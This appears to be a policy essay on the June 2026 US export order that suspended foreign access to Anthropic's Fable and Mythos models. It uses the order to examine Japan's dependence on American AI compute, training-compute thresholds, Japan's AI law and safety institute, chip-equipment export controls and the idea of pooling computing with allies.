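### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

Until 2026, American export controls mostly concerned chips. The order to Anthropic extended them to the use of a finished model over the internet. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the order an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. The department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on new technologies, and on regulations about foreign military intelligence.

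The US government's order to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had heard of a way to get around Fable's safety restrictions and use its hacking capabilities. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Some reports also mentioned fears that a group linked to China had used Mythos, but Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that these came from a single source.

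Japan had negotiated its access to Mythos only weeks before the order. At a meeting in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama that Japan's government and trusted financial institutions would have access within two weeks. Katayama told reporters that "when they say two weeks, it sometimes turns into four weeks", according to a transcript from the Financial Services Agency (2026). By 5 June, one week before the order, the government and some financial institutions had gained access, as Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported.

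Katayama first wrote that Japan's agreed rights had not changed, then said that the United States should explain the suspension, according to Diario Libre's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE. UU. por restricciones de uso* (2026). Both statements could be right. Japan gained access four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5, so it may have been using the April version, and Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. South Korea seems to have fared worse. Its government and companies had joined Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, and lost their access to Mythos, according to *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄* (최혜림, 2026).

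On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department then lifted the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access at the start of July, after a little under three weeks, according to ASCII's *Anthropic「Fable」輸出規制が解除 約3週間ぶり* (2026). These American organisations therefore regained access to the most capable model before anyone else, including allied governments.

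The order did little practical damage because it covered only two models and left other companies' available, but it still worried the Japanese government. In July the government was offering Japanese AI to India, Malaysia and other partners, partly because it feared foreign restrictions on software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026).

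GPUs in Japan would not have helped Japanese users of Fable, because access depended on the nationality of the company that owned the models. Anthropic may open a 500-megawatt site in Osaka from 2028, but an order that applies to foreigners anywhere would also apply to foreigners using models hosted there.

### How likely a cut-off is, and what it would stop

An American embargo on GPU sales to Japan looks very unlikely. The Biden administration exempted Japan from its strictest rule, and the Trump administration hasn't limited Japanese purchases. American chip factories also buy wafers and machines from Japan.

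Another sudden interruption in access to the newest models seems much more likely, perhaps probable within a few years. Officials need only send a letter, as they have before, and the models' hacking skills that alarmed them are improving. Hoefer warns that one-off decisions can add up to a set of rules that nobody has debated. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export law fits AI models badly, because the model stays in the United States while people abroad send it requests. The lack of clear rules makes the next decision hard to predict.

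| If Japan lost | First effect | What would still work | Has it happened to Japan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest American models | Users lose them within hours | Older American models, open-weight models, Japanese models | Yes, for under three weeks in 2026 |
| American cloud services in Japan | Probably more than half of the AI computing in the country stops | About 40,000 H100-equivalents at domestic operators | No |
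| New American GPUs | Orders fail, including Noetra's 27,500 GPUs | Installed chips | No |

If Japan lost the newest American models for a few weeks, it would need substitutes that already ran on Japanese machines. The largest Japanese operators together have about 23,000 GPUs, and one copy of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, needs about 64. They could run at most about 360 copies if their GPUs did nothing else, and each copy could serve many users at once. That would be enough for hospitals, ministries and banks to keep working, but not for the whole country's use of AI.

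A ministry may find a Chinese model an awkward substitute, however. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people tend to assume. They recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own machines and keep up ordinary cybersecurity, since most successful attacks still exploit basic mistakes.

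If Japan lost access to new GPUs while the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold each year, Japan's share would fall to about a sixth of its present level in two years.

China has put more direct pressure on Japan than the United States has. After Prime Minister Takaichi spoke about a possible Japanese military role in a crisis around Taiwan, China banned sales of goods with military uses to dozens of Japanese companies and halted exports of rare-earth metals, according to UA.News' *President Trump announces AI initiative at Manila summit*. A war over Taiwan would also stop most of the world's AI chip production, cutting off supply to both American and Japanese buyers.

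### Why governments regulate computing

The same features that let Washington withhold chips and cloud services also make computing a convenient target for AI regulation. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues identify four useful properties:

- *It is detectable.* A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity, and analysts can find such sites in satellite pictures.
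- *It is quantifiable.* Inspectors can count chips and multiply by their speed, as METI does for the clouds it subsidises.
- *It is excludable.* A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, and a cloud company can close an account.
- *Its supply chain is concentrated.* A few companies design and make nearly all the chips, so a government can control many buyers through a few sellers.

Governments could use these properties to see who is training large models, steer computing towards useful projects, or stop a dangerous training run. Some proposals would give countries with few chips a role. An international register of AI chips, for example, would show Japan where the large clusters were. Another idea is to lock a very large training run so that it can start only when several parties agree, and Japan could be one of those parties without owning the machine. Nobody has implemented either idea at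 scale, and a country with most of the chips has little reason to give others a veto.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that close monitoring of computing could expose trade secrets and private data, and could concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. They add that it could miss some dangers, because a small specialised model, such as one for designing pathogens, doesn't need a large cluster.

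### Training thresholds

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, measured in FLOP, above which the developer training a model has extra duties. Officials can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do, because the developer can work out the FLOP from how many chips it plans to use and for how many weeks.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also put models trained with less computing in this category. The duties apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

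California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

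The table uses estimates of training computing and assumes, as before, that clusters deliver 40% of their peak speed.

| Model or cluster | FLOP | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B (Japan, 2026) | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.6% |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (Japan, 2024) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China, 2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% | 4% |
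| GPT-5 (United States, 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 times | 66% |
| Three months on CHIE-4, Japan's largest known AI cluster | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.8 times | 28% |
| Three months on Noetra's planned system | 5.7 × 10^26 | 57 times | 5.7 times |

The two Japanese models are well below both thresholds, so a Japanese rule that used the EU's threshold and applied only to training inside Japan would probably cover nobody today. SoftBank could exceed the EU threshold by using all of CHIE-4 for about a month. From 2028, Noetra could exceed California's threshold in 16 days, so Japan would have its first domestic developer that other countries' frontier rules might cover.

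If the Japanese rule instead applied to every model on sale in Japan, as the EU's does in Europe, it would cover the large American developers. Japanese officials could then ask OpenAI how many FLOP it used to train a model, but like European officials now, they would struggle to check the answer. The records and most of the chips are in the United States, where only American authorities can easily inspect them. Richardson and colleagues suggest that data centre operators could keep such records and verify developers' statements. METI could ask this of the clouds it subsidises and of Noetra, though these would account for only a tiny part of the world's large training runs.

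The thresholds are also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Kimi K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5 on a broad index of abilities with less than half the computing that triggers the EU's presumption. If algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, abilities that took 10^25 FLOP to reach would take 10^24 about two years later. Regulators can lower the thresholds, but the rules would then cover more small developers, including Japanese ones. They can also test finished models, which requires skilled staff and access to the models but much less computing than training does.

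### Japan's AI law and its safety institute

Japan has chosen not to set such thresholds. Its AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, took full effect that September. The law lets the government issue guidance, request information from companies, investigate harmful AI systems and publish what it finds, including the names of the companies responsible. Prabhakar and colleagues note that it contains no penalties for private companies. To fine a company, officials would have to use another law, such as the privacy or copyright law.

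Japan's AI law has no penalties, which may suit a country that wants to attract developers. It also makes Japan's potential influence harder to judge, because the government has hardly tried to force AI companies to do anything. Japan has been stricter about smartphone software. A law fully in force since December 2025 made Apple and Google open their phones to rival app stores in Japan, although Japan makes neither company's operating system and hosts little of their computing.

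The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, develops methods and standards for testing AI. Tanabe, the Daiwa Institute of Research economist, expects the government's plan to strengthen the institute to take time. She thinks Japan will struggle to lead on international rules unless it soon has working examples of trustworthy AI at home and a good system for evaluating them.

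Britain shows that a country without much AI computing can build a system for testing AI models. It is as marginal as Japan in the census of large AI clusters, yet Anthropic worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention Japan's institute. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart published tests of Kimi K3 one week after its release. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

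Tests of this kind are cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full attempt at a simulated attack costs about £65. Running Kimi K3 would take up about 1% of ABCI 3.0. Japan's institute is therefore more likely to lack specialists, or early access to closed models, than computing. Early access depends on the developers' goodwill and on the US government, and Britain's close cooperation didn't spare British users in June.

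### Japan's export controls on chipmaking equipment

Japan can also restrict exports of the machines that chip factories need. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, but Chinese factories could still buy from Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Japan's own export licence requirement took effect in July 2023 and covers equipment including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin films, etching and printing circuits.

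Japan's export rules don't mention China. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for about 40 friendly countries and regions but need a separate licence for each sale elsewhere, so METI can block a delivery to a Chinese factory. The ministry has continued to extend the system under the same law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Its latest changes took effect in stages up to February 2026 and include a duty to report some technology transfers in advance, according to Thomson Reuters' *Japan updates export control regulations* (2025).

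These controls gave Japan some standing with the US government. When the United States extended its own rules in December 2024 to cover more foreign-made equipment, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they already had similar controls. So Japanese rather than American officials decide whether to allow most of these exports from Japan.

Japan's export controls on chipmaking equipment followed a policy that Washington had already chosen. It is much harder to find a case in which Japan's position in the supply chain changed an American decision about AI. The controls also cost Japanese companies sales and give China another reason to retaliate. Japan can probably use its equipment to take part in decisions about China's chips, but that gives it little say over how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model.

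### Pooling computing with allies

Middle-sized countries could try to gain influence by sharing the cost of a large machine. Sastry and colleagues discuss a joint international AI "megaproject", and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooled regional capability as one of several protections. The EU already pools computing capacity on a smaller scale through EuroHPC, a joint body that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them.

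Pooling existing chips would achieve little. About 18% of the computing capacity supplied since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, which would be about 3.6 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents running in March 2026. If American companies operate 56% of those 3.6 million, about 1.6 million remain. A coalition that collected a tenth of the remainder would have 160,000, slightly less than Noetra's planned system. Those chips would be spread across many countries, so it would be hard to use them together for one training run.

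Building a joint data centre makes more sense. If three partners each spent what Noetra's project may cost, they could pay for a site like Stargate Abilene in Texas, with about a million H100-equivalents. Their site would be 14% to 22% of the projected size of the largest American site in June 2028, compared with 2.5% to 4% for Noetra's system.

Countries sharing a joint machine would have to agree on where to put it, who gets time on it, and whether a model trained there belongs to all of them. The host country would have the strongest legal control over the machine. If the partners chose American chips, Washington could still refuse the sale. A joint machine would therefore cost each partner less than building its own, but they would still depend on American suppliers.

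Japan's agreements so far don't seem to include a shared machine. Japan and Germany agreed in October 2026 to hold a high-level dialogue on AI, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. In November, President Trump announced an AI "accelerator" at a summit with Japan, Australia and India. That month, Japan, the United States, Britain and others also moved to make AI supply chains more secure (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026)).

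Closer cooperation with the United States is further along. In October 2026, American and Japanese officials said that 11 joint scientific teams involving 12 US Department of Energy laboratories and 12 Japanese institutions had started work, according to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership*. The two governments also plan to combine Japanese robots and industrial data with American AI models.

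### How much say a small share of computing allows

This evidence may mean that a country with little computing has little say over AI rules. Japan has between 0.2% and 1.1% of the world's working AI capacity, so a Japanese order to stop training runs would rarely affect any. It also has no frontier developer whose engineers could tell officials what the next models will do. The June order is good evidence for this view, because one government switched off a product worldwide and its allies asked questions afterwards.

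The power the US government used in June came from its authority over Anthropic, and GPUs alone would not give Japan that power. GPUs matter indirectly, because a frontier developer needs a great many of them. If the Japanese government built large data centres and rented them to American developers, it would gain tax revenue and jobs. It could also threaten to shut the data centres, but a developer could then move its work elsewhere.

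The other reading is that market access, alliances and suppliers can make up for missing computing. The best example is the EU, whose members have only a small share of the world's AI computing, but American developers follow its rules to sell there. Japan's market is smaller, with 123 million people to the EU's roughly 450 million, and a government survey found that only about 33 million people in Japan use AI. A developer might leave Japan if the rules were very costly, but the smartphone law suggests that companies will accept quite demanding rules before they leave.

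When Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Several leading American developers have since published reports on how they follow the code. The process gave Japan influence over what companies disclose, but Japan can't use the code to force a company to delay a model or give a Japanese institute early access to it.

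Alliances help Japan but also limit what it can ask for. In their October statement, the American and Japanese governments agreed to promote a "pro-innovation regulatory environment" across the Indo-Pacific, which is close to the Trump administration's position. A Japanese law as strict as the EU's would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. In November, Takaichi joined a French-hosted international meeting on AI security and warned of cyberattacks and of losing control over advanced AI, according to UA.News' *Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi calls for AI cooperation*. Japan then declined to sign the closing document. Its chief cabinet secretary said no particular approach should be settled in advance at this stage, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad News.

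The evidence suggests that some of Japan's lack of influence is its own choice, because the government could impose much stricter rules than it has on AI products sold in Japan. Japan appears to have little say over which models American companies train and who may use them first, because those decisions depend on authority over the developers. Takaichi wants to host an AI summit soon, and Japan could usefully ask there for its safety institute to get early access to the next American models, on the same terms as Britain's institute.
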